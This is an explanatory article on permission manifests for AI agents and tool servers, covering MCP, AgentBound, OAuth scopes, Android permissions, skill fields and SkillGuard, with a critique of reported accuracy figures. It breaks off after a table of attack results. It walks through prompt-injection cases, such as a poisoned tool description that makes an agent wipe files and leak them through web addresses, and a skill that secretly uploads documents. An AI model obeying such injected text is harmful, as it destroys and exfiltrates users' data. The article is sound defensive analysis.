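# Permission manifests and permission hierarchies for AI agents

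## What agent permissions are and why they are declared in advance

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and other software to carry them out. It may read files, send email, query a database or pay an invoice. Its permissions are the kinds of access that the surrounding system allows it. The user, the user's employer or the agent's developer may decide what these permissions are, but sometimes no one decides deliberately.

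A permission manifest is a short machine-readable list that ships with a piece of software and names the kinds of access the software needs or may use. A permission hierarchy ranks permissions by how much each allows, so that whoever grants them can pick the narrowest one that suffices. Both have a history outside AI, in phone apps and web accounts. People can read and check a short list with a fixed vocabulary, but such a list cannot express many of the rules they would like to impose on an agent.

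### From a request to a tool call

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could write documentation for a folder of source code. The agent uses two helper programs, one that reads and writes files and one that fetches web pages, since the code may use outside libraries whose manuals are online. Both helpers are MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and it has become the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools, according to the US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). In July 2026, MCP's maintainers put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

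The programmer states the task and names the folder. The agent then requests a list of tools from each server. Under the *Tools* chapter (2026) of the Model Context Protocol specification, every tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The agent sends the list to the model along with the programmer's request. The model returns a tool call, a structured message containing a tool's name and arguments, such as read-file and the path of a source file. The agent passes the call to the server, the server opens the file, and the agent adds the contents to the model's next input. The next call might go to web-fetch with the address of a manual page. The loop runs until the model returns a final answer or the agent stops it because of a timeout or too many calls. In this example, the last call goes to write-file, which saves the documentation as a README in the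 folder.

The programmer chose the task, but the model chose each file and address, which is why the specification describes tools as "model-controlled". Nothing in the messages marks a file or address as off limits. A schema for read-file might require the path to be a string of text, and the path of a private key would meet that requirement. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny any call and that applications show confirmation prompts. A programmer with three hundred source files could face three hundred prompts before the first page of documentation appears.

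### Whose rights the server uses

An operating system grants a program access mainly according to the account it runs under. A local MCP server, one on the user's own machine, normally starts as a subprocess of the agent, so it runs under the user's account. According to the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers, the protocol's file server can perform any file operation that the user could do by hand. The documentation task requires one folder, one README and a manual or two, but the programmer's account also gives access to tax returns, saved passwords, the keys to other machines and every other project on the disk.

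Following the same guide, users can narrow this a little by listing permitted folders when they configure the file server. But only the server's own code enforces the list, not the operating system, so a malicious server can ignore it and a serious bug could let an honest server go outside it. MCP also has a feature called roots, which lets a client give a server a list of folders it should stay inside, but the protocol's maintainers deprecated it in July 2026.

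The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recomm ​end the stronger measure of starting local servers in a sandbox with few privileges and letting users add more as needed. The document illustrates the risk with a start-up command that runs a malicious package and, in the same line, posts the user's private key to an outside address.

### Hidden instructions and confused deputies

Broad permissions are riskier because a language model may act on instructions that didn't come from the user. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and developers have no fully reliable way to stop it from following instructions in the data. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. The attacker either types malicious text to the agent (direct injection) or puts it in a web page, email or tool description for the agent to read (indirect injection).

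Bühler and colleagues describe an indirect attack on the documentation agent. An attacker alters a tool description to instruct the model to overwrite every file it reads with empty content, supposedly for security, and to send the original contents to an outside address, supposedly for monitoring. The agent already has the tools to do both. The file server has the programmer's rights, so the overwriting succeeds. The web server can open any address, so the agent can send the stolen text by adding it to a web address after a question mark.

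The attacker in this story doesn't need any rights on the programmer's machine. Norm Hardy named this pattern the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler that had the right to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user who lacked that right asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave it the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler wrote the output to that file and destroyed the billing records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injection as a variant of this fault, in which text from an untrusted source gets the agent to act with the user's authority. The paper adds that the same tool can both require permission and expose the agent to untrusted text. An email inbox is an example, because the agent needs permission to read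 it and strangers can send instructions to it.

An agent can be misused even without instructions hidden in the text it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an agent has broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In another scenario, an intruder approves payments through a procurement agent, and the audit logs look normal because every action carries the agent's trusted identity.

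### Least privilege, and when to decide

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user of a system should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle its classic formulation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and they valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It does not prevent prompt injection, so the model may still follow the poisoned description. But if the file server can only read one folder and write one README, and the web server can only reach one documentation site, the damage is limited to something like a spoiled README.

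An agent's "job" is hard to define in advance. The developer of a file server does not know whose folders it will open, and the model chooses which manual pages to read during the task. Surapani and colleagues conclude that permission should be decided at the tool call, when the user, operation, target and arguments are all known. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks entitlements only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow" decision.

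There are good reasons to decide some permissions before an agent runs. A permission list that a reviewer has approved and a sandbox enforces stays the same even if an injected sentence changes what the model does. Bühler and colleagues base their proposal largely on this point. An administrator can also review the list once on behalf of a thousand employees, or compare it with a rival product's list. And a sandbox has to start with some set of visible folders, so someone must choose them beforehand.

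Permissions declared in advance can be narrowed later. In AgentBound, the scheme of Bühler and colleagues, the developer of a file server can declare in advance that it reads and writes files and does not need the network, and the user can supply the folder when the task begins. "Reading files" is a capability, one entry in the manifest's fixed vocabulary, and "reading this folder" is a runtime permission, which limits that capability to a concrete object. The permissions an agent holds at a given moment are its grant.

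### OAuth scopes and Android permissions

OAuth is the standard that lets a person authorize software to act on their account with another service without handing over the password. The software sends the person to that service, which shows a consent screen. If the person agrees, the service issues a token, which the software presents with each request. A scope is a named permission that goes with the token and covers a set of operations grouped by the service's designers. One scope might allow reading mail and another sending it. Scope names are short enough for a consent screen, but software cannot request less than the smallest available scope, and it can easily request more than it needs. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a server that advertises every scope it has and a client that requests them all. Anyone who steals the resulting token gains access to the files, the database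 and the administrator's functions. MiniScope, a framework for agents that call tools, addresses this by ordering scopes and looking for the smallest sufficient grant.

Android, Google's operating system for phones, is the closest precedent for the agent manifest. It has a fixed set of permissions, such as camera, location and internet access, and developers list the ones their app needs in a manifest inside the app. Until 2015, users saw the list at installation and had to accept all of it or do without the app. Since Android 6.0, an app has to ask for permissions that Google classes as dangerous, such as camera and location, while it is running, and users can refuse and keep the app. Less sensitive permissions, such as internet access, are still granted at installation. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the operating system itself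 checks each attempt to reach a protected resource, however the developer wrote the app. MCP servers have no such common layer, so each developer writes the authorization logic for a server or leaves it out.

### Auditability and expressiveness

Auditability is how easily a reviewer can tell what a declaration allows and check that the declaration is accurate. Expressiveness is how finely a scheme can separate allowed from forbidden actions, for example by a call's arguments, earlier events or the origin of a piece of data. More expressive schemes tend to be harder to audit.

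The rule "may use the network" is easy to read, and a reviewer can test it by searching the code for network calls or by cutting the connection to see what breaks. But it allows the documentation agent to send the whole repository to a stranger as well as to fetch a manual page. The rule "may email only people already in this thread, and never attach private files" is much closer to what a user means. To apply it, though, a program must establish who is in the thread and which files are private at the moment of sending. The rule leaves open whether a person in blind copy counts, who labels the files, and what happens if the model pastes the text of a private file into the body of the message. A reviewer who wants to vouch for the rule has to examine the answers to these questions and the software that supplies them.

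The NSA describes a case in which a coarse permission did harm. Users of the GitHub MCP server gave its tools blanket access to act on their behalf in both private and public repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. Listing a separate permission for each repository would have helped a good deal, since an agent that can open only a public repository has no private code to leak. But this would not have helped a user whose task involved both kinds of repository. That user needs a rule about where data may go once the agent has read it, which a plain list of capabilities cannot express.

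### Request, limit or advance approval

A manifest entry such as "read files" can be a request, an enforced upper limit or an advance approval, depending on the system. A request gives the software no access until somebody agrees to it. An upper limit is the most the software can obtain, whatever anybody agrees to later. The camera entry in a current Android manifest is both, because the user must approve camera access and the system refuses any permission that the manifest omits. AgentBound also treats its manifests as limits, and stops the run if an agent tries to add a permission outside them. An advance approval lets the software use the access without further approval. Accepting permissions at installation had this effect on early versions of Android.

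The distinction matters most when the list is wrong. Suppose a file server's manifest includes network access that the server never uses. If the entry is a request, the user sees an unnecessary prompt. If it is a limit, an attacker who takes over the server may be able to send data out over the network, and if it is an advance approval, the attacker can do so without anybody seeing a prompt. If no software enforces the list, leaving the entry out achieves nothing, because the server has the user's full rights anyway. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has declarations that are not enforced, such as the annotations developers use to describe how a tool behaves. Its specification requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

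Advance approvals can also become outdated. According to the NSA, an MCP server that a user has already approved can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval. The NSA cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after the second use. A server may also apply an approval to a different caller. Huang and colleagues examined 6,137 MCP servers and found insecure authorization in 2,846 (46.4 per cent). These servers either lacked the authorization check or stored an earlier approval and applied it to later calls regardless of who made them.

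The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a related attack on servers that act as a go-between for an outside service and use one fixed identity for all their clients. A user approves access once, and the outside service records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers their own client with the go-between and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access to the user's account.

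## Writing a manifest for a tool server

In an AgentBound manifest, the developer of an MCP server lists the kinds of access the server needs, chosen from a set of eighteen. The developer can narrow an entry with a fixed detail, such as the one web address the server contacts, but cannot add new kinds of access to the set.

### Where the vocabulary came from

Bühler and colleagues searched two indexes of research papers for applications of AI agents and found 23 papers. They dropped 12 that dealt with non-technical matters, such as the effect of agents on society, and drew 16 use cases from the other 11. The use cases include web retrieval, tutoring, legal drafting, traffic planning and robotics. They then broke each use case into technical actions and matched each action to the nearest Android permission. For example, an agent that searches the web needs Android's internet permission, and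 a medical agent might also need permissions for the camera, microphone, storage and body sensors.

MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, so the team next compared their list with the macOS permission system. They removed permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors. They also merged Android permissions that covered nearly the same thing, so precise and approximate location became plain location. Finally, they added environment variables, control of other processes and the clipboard, which none of the use cases required but desktop programs rely on. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to supply passwords and the keys to online services.

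The finished vocabulary has five categories:

| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Filesystem | read files; write files; delete files |
| System | read environment variables; set environment variables; run operating-system commands; list, stop or interact with processes |
| Network | make outgoing connections; accept incoming connections; use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | camera; microphone; speaker; screen capture |
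| Others | location; show notifications; read the clipboard; write to the clipboard |

The final list drops some earlier distinctions. The personal-assistant use case called for Android's permission to read the calendar, but the list has no calendar entry. A server that reads a calendar would presumably declare file or network access, depending on where the calendar is stored, and its user would see the same entry as for any other file or website.

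### The file server and the web server

An AgentBound manifest is a small file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It contains a one-sentence description for human reviewers and a list of capabilities. For the documentation agent's file server, the description explains that the server gives the model access to local files, and the list has two entries, `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`. The web server needs only one capability, and its manifest looks like this:

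```json
{
  "description": "MCP server allows fetching content from arbitrary websites.",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client"
  ]
}
```

A reviewer can read both manifests in a few seconds and see that the web server should not access local files and the file server should not access the network. If either server attempts such access, something is wrong.

The file server's manifest also omits the capability to delete files, but a server that can write to a file can still erase its contents. The poisoned tool description in the earlier example contained an instruction to do this. Bühler and colleagues note that some enforcement software may treat writing and deleting as one capability. In their own scheme, the user can give read-only or read-write access to a folder, but can't allow writing without deleting.

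One manifest covers the whole server, however many tools it offers. The file server has one tool for reading and another for writing, and the manifest cannot limit a capability to just one of them.

### From a capability to a folder or an address

The capabilities in a manifest don't grant access by themselves. When the documentation agent first runs, it has to turn each capability into runtime permissions, and the user sees a consent dialog for each permission. For the file server, the user approves reading the source code folder and writing the README. For the web server, whose description covers arbitrary websites, the user enters the address of one documentation site. The scheme requires an exact address, but the sandbox filters by host, so approving one page allows access to everything on that host.

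Some of these details never change. A server that contacts only one weather service needs the same address on every run, so its developer can write that address into the manifest. The agent's developer can then import the manifest instead of defining the address again. Details that vary between runs, such as the working folder, need the user's consent each time.

*agent-bound*, an experimental imitation of the scheme by the GitHub user dortort (2026), implements seven of the capabilities. Whoever launches a server narrows its permissions by passing in lists of readable folders, permitted hosts and environment variables. If `/data/project` is on the folder list, a check on a configuration file inside that folder succeeds and a check on the system's password file fails, even though both requests fall under the same manifest entry, `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`.

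Who can best fill in these details depends on the capability. The developer usually knows which online service a server contacts and which environment variable holds its key, while the user knows which folder the job concerns. For a general web-fetching server, nobody may know the addresses beforehand, so the user must either guess at a list of sites or answer a dialog whenever the model requests a new one.

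### Drafting a manifest with a language model

Few developers will write a manifest for a format that nobody requires yet. Bühler and colleagues therefore built a generator, an agent that reads a server's code and documentation and drafts the manifest for the developer to review. It works in two stages:

1. A model explores the repository and writes a short description and a minimal list of capabilities, with a reason for each. The generator runs this stage five times, because the model's answers vary from one run to the next.
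2. A second model receives the five drafts, along with access to the code, and merges them into one manifest.

Ordinary program code checks the models' output and rejects any capability that is outside the vocabulary, lacks a reason or is a duplicate. These checks guarantee that the manifest is well formed, but not that it is accurate. If a model overlooks a network call, its manifest omits network access and still passes the checks.

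The generator skips the files of outside libraries so that large repositories don't overwhelm the model. This seems reasonable but carries a risk, because if a server writes a cache to disk only through a library, its own code may contain no sign of file writing.

In the experiments, GPT-5 mini wrote the drafts and GPT-5 merged them. The team observed that reasoning-oriented models tended to answer without opening the files and to make things up, although they left GPT-5's reasoning on for the merging. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. Generating two manifests for each of 296 servers, one in AgentBound's vocabulary and one in Android's, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

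Fixed rules are an alternative to a model. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a program whose rules link patterns in Python code and tool descriptions to capability families such as running commands or writing files. A reviewer who doubts a finding can look up the rule behind it, while a model's stated reason is harder to check. But the generator in dortort's version also relies on pattern matching, and its documentation warns of false alarms and of missed access when a program constructs its calls dynamically.

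### What 296 manifests have in common

Bühler and colleagues took the 300 MCP servers with the most stars on GitHub from PulseMCP, a directory that listed about 6,000 in September 2025. (Stars are GitHub's version of bookmarks, and a rough measure of popularity.) Four servers failed to download or were corrupted. The generated manifests for the other 296 contained these capabilities most often:

| Capability | Share of manifests |
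|---|---|
| Make outgoing connections | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables | 79.6% |
| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |
| Accept incoming connections | 30.6% |

The last bar in the team's chart groups the other capabilities at 65.6 per cent. According to the text, only a small minority of servers run commands, create processes or use peripherals. Both can be true if the bar is the sum of the individual percentages, but the paper doesn't define it. The chart does show that none of these other capabilities is more common than incoming connections, at 30.6 per cent.

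These percentages are based on the permissions a model listed after reading the servers' code. Nobody measured what the servers do when they run. The percentages also depend on the permission vocabulary. When the same generator used Android's permission list for the same servers, the share listed as reading files fell from 74.1 to 50.3 per cent, and the share listed as having network access rose from 83.1 to 90.5 per cent. Part of the difference arises because Android's internet permission isn't limited to outgoing connections, and an Android app can read its own private files without any permission.

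The second run also tested whether AgentBound's vocabulary was complete. A few manifests in Android's vocabulary contained phone permissions that AgentBound lacks, such as reading text messages. These servers used a command-line program to control a phone attached to the computer, which AgentBound's entry for running commands covers. The team concluded that their vocabulary captures everything real servers use, but the test is too weak to establish that. They derived their vocabulary from Android's, so comparing the two can mainly expose mistakes in the pruning and merging. If desktop servers need a kind of access that neither vocabulary lists, neither run would have found it, because the generator rejects unlisted entries. The team acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the list may not be exhaustive.

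The more serious problem for a reviewer is that the manifests are so alike. The percentages that declare outgoing connections and file reading add up to 157.2, so at least 57.2 per cent of the manifests must declare both. By the same reasoning, at least 36.8 per cent declare outgoing connections, environment variables and file reading. Stealing a secret from a computer requires reading it and sending it somewhere, and more than half of these popular servers declare the access for both.

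A server that fetches weather forecasts and one that queries a company's payroll service could have identical lists of capabilities, because each makes outgoing connections and reads a key from an environment variable. They differ only in which address they contact and which key they read, so a reviewer who approves one based on its list has no grounds to refuse the other.

The permission list is of some use for comparing servers. About half the servers in the sample declare permission to write files, so that entry helps tell them apart, and rare entries are also informative. For example, a reviewer would have reason to ask why a note-taking server declares the microphone. But for most servers, reviewers have to rely mostly on paths, addresses and variable names, and the user or the agent's developer supplies many of those after the manifest has been written.

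*My Credentials, Please* (2026) presents MCP-FSD, a scanner for finding vulnerable tool servers. It infers a least-privilege boundary for each tool rather than for the server as a whole. A language model finds the parameters through which a tool receives file paths, then examines how those paths reach file operations and whether the code validates them. The scanner then runs selected servers to see whether they return the contents of files outside the boundary. The inferred boundary might also make a sensible default for a consent dialog, which now depends on the user knowing the right folder.

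### How accurate the generated manifests are

According to the paper's abstract, the generator produces policies with 80.9 per cent accuracy. That figure comes from a survey that few developers answered. The team opened an issue, a public discussion thread, on the GitHub page of each of the 96 most popular servers. There they showed developers the generated manifest and asked whether the capabilities were correct and whether any were missing.

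Of the 96 issues, 71 (74 per cent) got no reply. Developers accepted 17 manifests (17.7 per cent), rejected four (4.2 per cent) and were still discussing another four (4.2 per cent). The 80.9 per cent appears to be the 17 accepted manifests as a share of the 21 that got a verdict. If the four undecided ones count as not accepted, the share drops to 17 out of 25, or 68 per cent.

Even if the 21 verdicts came from a random sample of developers, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 92 per cent. The sample wasn't random, and Bühler and colleagues list non-response among the threats to their findings. The direction of the bias this causes is hard to judge, because a busy maintainer might ignore a correct manifest that needs no fixing or a wrong one that nothing depends on.

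None of the developers who replied pointed out a missing capability, so the paper reports a recall (the share of needed capabilities that the generator found) of 100 per cent. I am wary of this number, and the team's own second check is a good reason to doubt it.

For that check, two of the authors wrote manifests by hand for the 48 most popular of the same 96 servers. Each took 24 servers and spent about eight hours on them, or 20 minutes per server. They compared their manifests with the generated ones, capability by capability, and 787 of the 816 yes-or-no judgements (96.4 per cent) matched. Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the generator had left out and six were unnecessary capabilities that it had added. The authors checked only half of the servers and found 23 omissions, while the developers who replied had reported none. The developers may have skimmed the list, or the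 authors may have declared too much, and no server had a second reader who could settle it.

The 816 judgements are 48 servers times 17 capabilities, but the published vocabulary has 18. Counting writing and deleting as one capability would explain the difference, though the paper doesn't give a reason. The difference hardly affects the result, since 29 mismatches out of 864 judgements would mean 96.6 per cent agreement.

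It matters more that the 96.4 per cent counts shared omissions as successes. Most servers need only a few capabilities, so most of the matches are cases where both manifests leave out a capability such as the camera or Bluetooth. The worst result in the sample was for a server called Clerk, whose generated manifest lacked four capabilities and still scored 76.5 per cent. An empty manifest would get the same score for any server that needs four capabilities. A manifest with the same three entries for every server (outgoing connections, environment variables and reading files), written without opening the code, would agree with the generated ones on about 88 per cent of judgements, if the chart's last bar is indeed a sum.

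The paper's precision and recall for this check are also puzzling. Precision is the share of declared capabilities that a server needs. With 23 omissions and six needless additions, pooled recall must be lower than pooled precision, yet the paper reports 0.96 for recall and 0.94 for precision. If the 48 manifests have three to four entries each, as the percentages for all 296 suggest, recall is roughly 0.86 to 0.89.

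Whole manifests give a fairer comparison with the developers' verdicts. The generated manifest was identical to the handwritten one for 28 of the 48 servers, or 58 per cent. Of the other 20, 14 differed by one capability, four by two, one by three and one by four. A developer who uses the generator can therefore expect a decent first draft that needs correcting about two times in five.

Omitted and needless capabilities call for different checks. AgentBound blocks whatever a manifest omits, so an omission causes a failure when somebody uses the affected feature. A needless capability causes no failure, so somebody has to read the manifest to find it. Merging the five drafts seems to help with needless capabilities. For the manifests that developers accepted, the drafts often contained extra capabilities, such as running commands or capturing the screen, which the merging step removed. That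 step might also have caused some of the 23 omissions, but the team didn't report testing this.

Neither check covered the fixed addresses and variable names that the generator found, which distinguish one server from another, so their accuracy is unknown. The team sent developers only the list of capabilities, and the comparison with handwritten manifests also covered only capabilities.

### What developers asked for

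Some of the replies contained better criticism than the verdicts. One developer objected that the server did not need to read files, since it only talked to online services. Another objected that the manifest appeared to request all environment variables when the server used only a few. On an ordinary developer's machine, those variables might include the keys to a cloud account and a payment service.

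Bühler and colleagues reply that AgentBound would ask the user for the specific variables at run time. That limits the access, but it leaves the decision to the user, who has little basis for judging a variable name shown in a dialog. The developer chose the name and can put it in the manifest once, where every reviewer will see it. The format already allows fixed details of this kind, so listing the names would only make the file slightly longer.

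Other developers wanted to separate required capabilities from optional ones. A server might need the network for its main job and write files only when somebody exports a report. AgentBound's flat list doesn't mark which capability is optional, so a cautious user who doesn't approve any folder for writing cannot tell from the manifest whether the server would lose one feature or stop working. With an "optional" label, an administrator could start the server without file writing and add it when somebody needs the export.

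*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a much fuller manifest for a file server. It would list the server's identity and version, each operation with its parameter types, the permissions with explicit limits on their scope, an expiry time and the publisher's cryptographic signature. The paper offers this as an illustration and says a real version would need formal specification and testing. The expiry time would address the stale approvals that the NSA describes, because somebody would have to renew the grant. The signature would let a reviewer confirm who published the manifest and that nobody had altered it since, but it would not show that the manifest is accurate.

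Each addition also gives the reviewer more to check. A manifest with two capabilities takes seconds to read, but one for a server with thirty operations, each with its own parameters and restrictions, could be several pages long. An administrator with fifty such servers to approve may go back to reading only the descriptions.

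## Writing manifests for agent skills and for websites

A reviewer can at least search a tool server's code for network calls, but a skill may contain no code. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that needs only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Skill authors can add scripts, reference documents and templates. When an agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill. If the model selects one for the task, the agent adds the full text of SKILL.md to the model's input and opens the other files as needed.

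Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

### Why instructions are hard to declare

Suppose a skill tidies up meeting notes, and its last line tells the agent to send the result to everyone who attended. The skill's folder contains no email code. The agent already has an email tool, and the skill changes what the model decides to do with it. Anyone who writes a manifest for this skill has to predict how a model will carry out the instructions, and two models may use different tools. One might look up the attendees in a calendar, while another searches old messages for their addresses.

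Skills also weaken a common defence against prompt injection, which is to treat outside text as data and try to stop the model from following instructions in it. A skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow.

Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. A plugin's manifest listed the only operations the model could call, and the code ran on the plugin provider's servers. The skill format has no such binding declaration. They argue that this undermines sandboxes too, because nobody can judge whether a sandbox is tight enough if the skill's author never had to state what the skill needs. They also describe a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

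### The allowed-tools field

One field in the skill format looks like a permission manifest. The optional `allowed-tools` line at the top of SKILL.md lists tools by name, and the specification gives `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read` as an example. Bash runs shell commands, git manages versions of source code, and jq extracts data from JSON files. The specification defines the field as a list of tools "that are pre-approved to run". The definition does not forbid other tools, so it does not make the list an upper limit.

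A skill's `allowed-tools` field approves the listed tools in advance. According to *Extend Claude with skills*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, every tool remains callable while a skill is active, and the user's ordinary permission settings govern the tools that the field omits. A skill with the line `allowed-tools: Read` can therefore still instruct the agent to upload a file, and the user's settings determine whether a prompt appears first.

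If a skill's author leaves a tool off the list, the user therefore sees an extra prompt, whereas in AgentBound the same omission breaks a feature. Even a skill with a short list may be harmful, but a long list is a reason to look closer because it removes prompts that might have stopped an attack.

The entries can be broad or narrow. `Bash(git:*)` appears to cover every git command, including a forced push, which can overwrite the history of a shared repository. Anthropic's example of a skill for saving changes approves only `git add`, `git commit` and `git status`. Another of its examples approves a single script in the skill's folder. This grant is narrow, but it covers whatever the script contains, so a reviewer has to read the script as well.

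In Claude Code, the approval ends when the user sends the next message, even though the skill's text stays in the conversation. It also applies the field for skills that come with a code repository, including in unattended runs in a folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that such a skill can give itself broad access, and advises users to review the field before running the agent there.

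Depending on where a skill runs, the field can act as an approval or a limit, or have no effect. According to GitHub, an unlisted tool triggers a prompt in Copilot, much as in Claude Code. The documentation of Brainwires, a small software library for agents, describes the list as a restriction on what the skill can use. As of May 2026, Anthropic supported the field in its command-line program but not in the software kit developers use to build their own agents. The specification labels the field experimental and warns that support may vary. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the whole document "quite heavily under-specified" the day after its release as a standard.

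Claude Code has a second field, `disallowed-tools`, which does remove tools while a skill is active. It isn't part of the standard, and Anthropic's upload service rejects any skill that includes a non-standard field. An author has no way to ship a restriction that works everywhere.

### SkillGuard's permissions

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, propose a separate manifest for skills and software to enforce it. They describe a skill as acting on two planes. On the context plane it changes what the model reads and how it reasons, and on the action plane it leads to tool calls with effects outside the model. Their vocabulary has 21 protected objects in eight groups:

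| Group | Protected objects |
|---|---|
| Storage | files |
| Code repository | source code; commits (saved changes) |
| Network | web pages; external online services |
| Execution | containers; processes; interactive programming sessions |
| Hardware | camera; microphone; screen; input devices |
| System | shell profile; environment variables; scheduled jobs; software packages |
| Secrets | keys, passwords and certificates |
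| Agent ecosystem | tools; sub-agents; context; policy |

Each object has its own permissions, such as read, write and delete for a file, and each permission has a protection level. For instance, reading source code is "normal", writing a file is "dangerous", and pushing commits to a remote repository is "system". A fourth level, "redact", applies to secrets.

The last group has no counterpart in AgentBound. It covers handing work to another agent, loading text into the model's input, and changing the agent's own permission rules. SkillGuard also separates fetching a web page from posting data to one, whereas AgentBound has a single entry for outgoing connections. This separation helps less than it seems to, because fetching a page can also send data out. In the attack on the documentation agent, the stolen text left the machine in the address of a page that the agent fetched. SkillGuard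 would presumably class that request as fetching, which has the level "normal".

### From a manifest entry to a decision

A SkillGuard manifest is a list of entries. Each one names a capability and an effect, which can be allow, confirm or deny. An entry can also have a priority, which settles conflicts with other entries, and constraints, such as a list of permitted path prefixes or of forbidden command patterns. An entry for a skill that edits Word documents might look like this:

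```json
{
  "capability": "file.write",
  "effect": "confirm",
  "priority": 50,
  "constraints": {
    "workspace_only": true,
    "resource_scope": ["reports/"]
  },
  "fallback_msg": "This skill wants to save a document."
}
```

When a session starts, SkillGuard loads the workspace's default entries. It adds the manifest's entries when the agent loads the skill, and the user's approvals as they are given. The combined list is the policy for the session. A reviewer who reads only the skill's manifest can't be sure what the skill will be allowed to do, because a default with a different priority may override one of the manifest's entries.

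Suppose the user asks for a correction to `reports/q3.docx`. The decision goes through these steps:

1. The agent is about to call its file-writing tool. SkillGuard intercepts the call and translates the tool's name into the capability `file.write`. Agents name their tools differently, so each agent needs its own translation table, but the same manifest works for all of them.
2. SkillGuard looks for matching entries in the session's policy and finds the one above.
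3. It checks the constraints. The file is inside the workspace and its path begins with `reports/`, so the entry applies.
4. The effect is "confirm", so the user sees a prompt and can allow the call once, allow it for the session, or deny it. An approval for the session keeps the original constraints. A later write to `reports/q4.docx` would go through without a prompt, but the approval would not cover a write to the user's login keys.

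Shell commands need an extra step because a single command can read files, install packages and contact a server. If the policy allows the agent to run a command, SkillGuard first passes it to a small read-only agent. This second agent reads the command and any workspace scripts it refers to, then lists the capabilities they require. SkillGuard checks each capability against the policy, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

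Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a Word skill to which an attacker has added a plausible line about running a backup script. The script sends the finished document to the attacker's server. The small agent reads the script and finds that it posts data to the web, which the manifest doesn't declare, so SkillGuard blocks it. But a language model supplies the list of capabilities, so the mechanical comparison with the policy can only catch what the model identified.

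The paper is inconsistent about capabilities that the manifest doesn't declare. In its description of access control, the user decides whether to grant a request for one. In its description of enforcement, SkillGuard blocks any action that has no matching entry. The manifest is a list of requests that the user can extend under the first description, but an upper limit under the second, which the experiments used.

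### How much of real skills the vocabulary covers

To test the vocabulary, the team took 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They chose 20 from each of its 63 categories, half by popularity and half at random. Two authors read each skill and marked every instruction to act on a concrete resource, then matched the resources to the list of protected objects. They found 1,408 mentions of resources, and the vocabulary covered 1,407 of them (99.93 per cent).

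The vocabulary has a name for nearly everything the annotators marked, but the coverage figure doesn't measure whether those names are precise enough to separate safe uses from harmful ones. High coverage is not hard to reach with categories as wide as "files" and "tools". The annotation also left out much of what makes skills difficult. In 476 of the 1,260 skills (38 per cent), the annotators found no explicit instruction about a resource, and the team excluded these skills from the count. They may consist entirely of advice that shapes the model's choices. Only two of the 1,408 mentions concerned context, the object meant to represent the plane on which skills differ from servers.

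The same annotation suggests that prompts would be common. The paper classifies 1,157 permission mentions by protection level, and 611 of them (53 per cent) were "dangerous", the level at which SkillGuard asks the user. (The paper counts 1,578 mentions in all and doesn't explain the difference.)

### What SkillGuard blocked

For the attack tests, Pan and colleagues used 50 cases from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with altered versions. Each case had a contextual version, in which the malicious instruction blends into the skill's normal procedure, and an obvious one, in which it stands out. Two of the paper's authors wrote the manifests by hand from the safe skills, and could run the skills to see what they did. These manifests are probably better than most skill authors would write. They contain 171 entries, an average of 7.4 per skill. That implies about 23 distinct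 skills, so many of the 50 cases must use the same skill as another case.

The team ran each case on three agents with and without SkillGuard, and a language model judged whether the attack and the user's own task had succeeded. The arrows show the change when SkillGuard was on:

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
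| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

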